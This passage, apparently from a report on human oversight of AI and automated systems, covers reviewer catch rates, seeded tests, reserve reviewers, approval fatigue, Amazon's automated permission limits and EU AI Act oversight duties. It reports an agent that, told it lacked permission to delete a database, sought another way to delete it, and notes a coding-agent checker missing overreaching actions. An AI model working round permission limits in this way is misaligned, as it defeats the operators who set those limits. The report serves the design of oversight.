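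If the catch rate had fallen to 40%, however, the reviewer would find only about four errors a day after the same jump, and the chance of the trigger going off on the first day would be 21%. A fall in the catch rate on seeded tests should therefore also be a trigger, even if the reviewer is finding no more errors than usual.

The organisation also needs enough people to act on the trigger. It has cut its reviewers from ten to one, and each can check 1,000 items a day. If every item needs a check again, the remaining reviewer handles 1,000 a day and the other 9,000 join a queue, which reaches 90,000 items after ten working days. If the nine former reviewers then came back, the team could keep up with new work but not reduce the queue. Clearing it would take five more people another 18 working days.

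Most organisations could not hold back 90,000 items. They would probably release them unchecked, so full review would be required but not carried out. Asking the one reviewer to work faster would not solve the problem either, since airport screeners' hit rate fell during long sessions with a high workload.

One alternative is to slow the system down to the 1,000 items a day that the reviewer can check. This needs no extra staff but cuts output by 90%, which a business might tolerate for a day but a hospital might not. The other is to keep the nine former reviewers in reserve. They could move to other jobs and spend one working day in 20 on review, which would take 9/20 of a full-time post in total. The disruption is greater when the trigger goes off and all nine leave their other work, possibly for a false alarm. An organisation that can't accept this could cut review less deeply, so it has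 fewer people to call back.

Somebody must also have the authority to stop the system. At Uber, a manager warned executives about the test cars five days before the fatal crash, and the cars kept driving. The EDPS checklist includes a formal power for operators to pause or halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic problem.

### Practice without the system

Reserve reviewers are useful only if they can still find errors. The EDPS checklist suggests periodically testing operators' decisions without the automated system and rotating operators between tasks. Mitchell and colleagues want people to do the underlying work without AI regularly, partly so that an organisation keeps someone who understands the work well enough to review it.

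Unaided practice can harm the people the work serves. In the study of US veterans' hospitals, having AI devices raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about five percentage points compared with hospitals that did not receive them. If practice meant switching the AI off, roughly one patient in 20 might go home with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with it. Practising on recorded cases avoids this, as does another of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals, in which reviewers record their own verdict before they see the system's. Reviewers then get practice and patients still benefit from the software, although the organisation saves no time on those items.

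How much practice people need is also uncertain, because the colonoscopy studies disagree about whether unaided work gets worse at all. An organisation could start with a few unaided tests a year and schedule more practice only if scores fall. New staff will probably need more from the start.

### Better approvals or automated limits

Mitchell and colleagues agree with some technology companies that people who approve an agent's actions all day stop paying attention, but the two groups disagree about what to do next.

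Besides the measures above, Mitchell and colleagues suggest changes to software that would help reviewers stay attentive. It could ask the reviewer a question at important moments, such as what assumption the approval rests on. It could also present related changes together once they are finished, instead of interrupting for each one. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to limit shifts, enforce breaks, drop output targets that discourage careful checking, and stop anyone who benefits from an agent's output from approving it. They recommend using several of these measures together, because breaks, planted errors and audits still work when a reviewer's judgement has slipped.

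Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, would stop relying on repeated approvals. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing…*, he compares them to alarms in an emergency room, where a new nurse responds to every alarm at first but misses a real emergency after weeks of false ones. If people become careless even when a life is at stake, he argues, they will also become careless when approving agents' actions.

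Amazon instead uses fixed rules against destructive actions, caps each agent's permissions, and generates narrower permissions for each task. Each agent has its own identity in the activity logs, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for what it does. A Google Cloud executive described a similar change in cybersecurity, from defence with people inside the process to AI-led defence that people oversee.

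Others argue from the volume of work. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap*, an article from a security industry association, argues that a strategy has already failed if it depends on a person spotting a 0.05 mm deviation in a 10,000-line agent log. It proposes that people audit the rules and limits instead of individual transactions. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* describes using separate AI reviewers to pick out work that people should examine more closely.

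Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer limits. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that the company sells agent services, and that customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each action. Hembree adds that this doesn't make Brandwine wrong.

A bigger problem is that somebody has to think of a limit before the agent needs it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Brandwine acknowledges that none of Amazon's layers is foolproof. He describes an agent that was supposed to upgrade a database but became fixed on deleting and recreating it. When told that it lacked permission to delete the database, it looked for another way to do so. Explaining that deletion would disrupt live services worked much better, he said, but The Next Web gives no figures.

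The extra questions and forced pauses that Mitchell and colleagues propose add work for people who already have too much, and they concede that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They argue that better tools alone are not enough, because explanations still depend on the reader's attention and can be wrong. They also reject the idea that people will adapt as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't show that the proposed measures would raise the catch rate by a useful amount. Mitchell and colleagues call for research to evaluate such measures.

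In practice, the two positions overlap a good deal. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval, and Amazon still holds a person responsible. They disagree mainly about harmful actions that no existing rule forbids. The coding-agent studies suggest how to divide the work. Claude Code's classifier was far better than testers at stopping obviously dangerous commands, but the product's checker missed more than half of the overreaching actions when the user had not stated the limits. Automated limits should therefore handle dangers that people can describe in advance. People should set those limits and decide the few cases that depend on information the system doesn't have.

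Automated limits need measured catch rates too. These are much easier to measure than people's, since an organisation can try thousands of forbidden actions on a copy of the system overnight. But a gap in a shared rule affects every agent that uses it, whereas tired reviewers don't all miss the same things. Holding someone responsible afterwards gives them a reason to set limits carefully but doesn't stop an error that is already under way.

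### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Most ordinary uses of coding agents would probably fall outside it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and the oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it, and stop the system safely.

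For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

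Article 14 does not require a measured catch rate or set a minimum one, and it doesn't mention seeded tests or a rule for restoring review. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the bias led students to follow fewer wrong instructions but did not reduce the number of events they missed. A regulator could argue that an organisation must show through testing that its oversight is "effective". But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete, testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choice after the fact.

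These duties have not taken effect yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the EU has since postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

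Technical standards could provide a more specific requirement. The *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard published in August by the German standards body DIN, has clauses on testing for automation bias, overload and retrospective review. Public comments on the draft closed on 7 October 2026.
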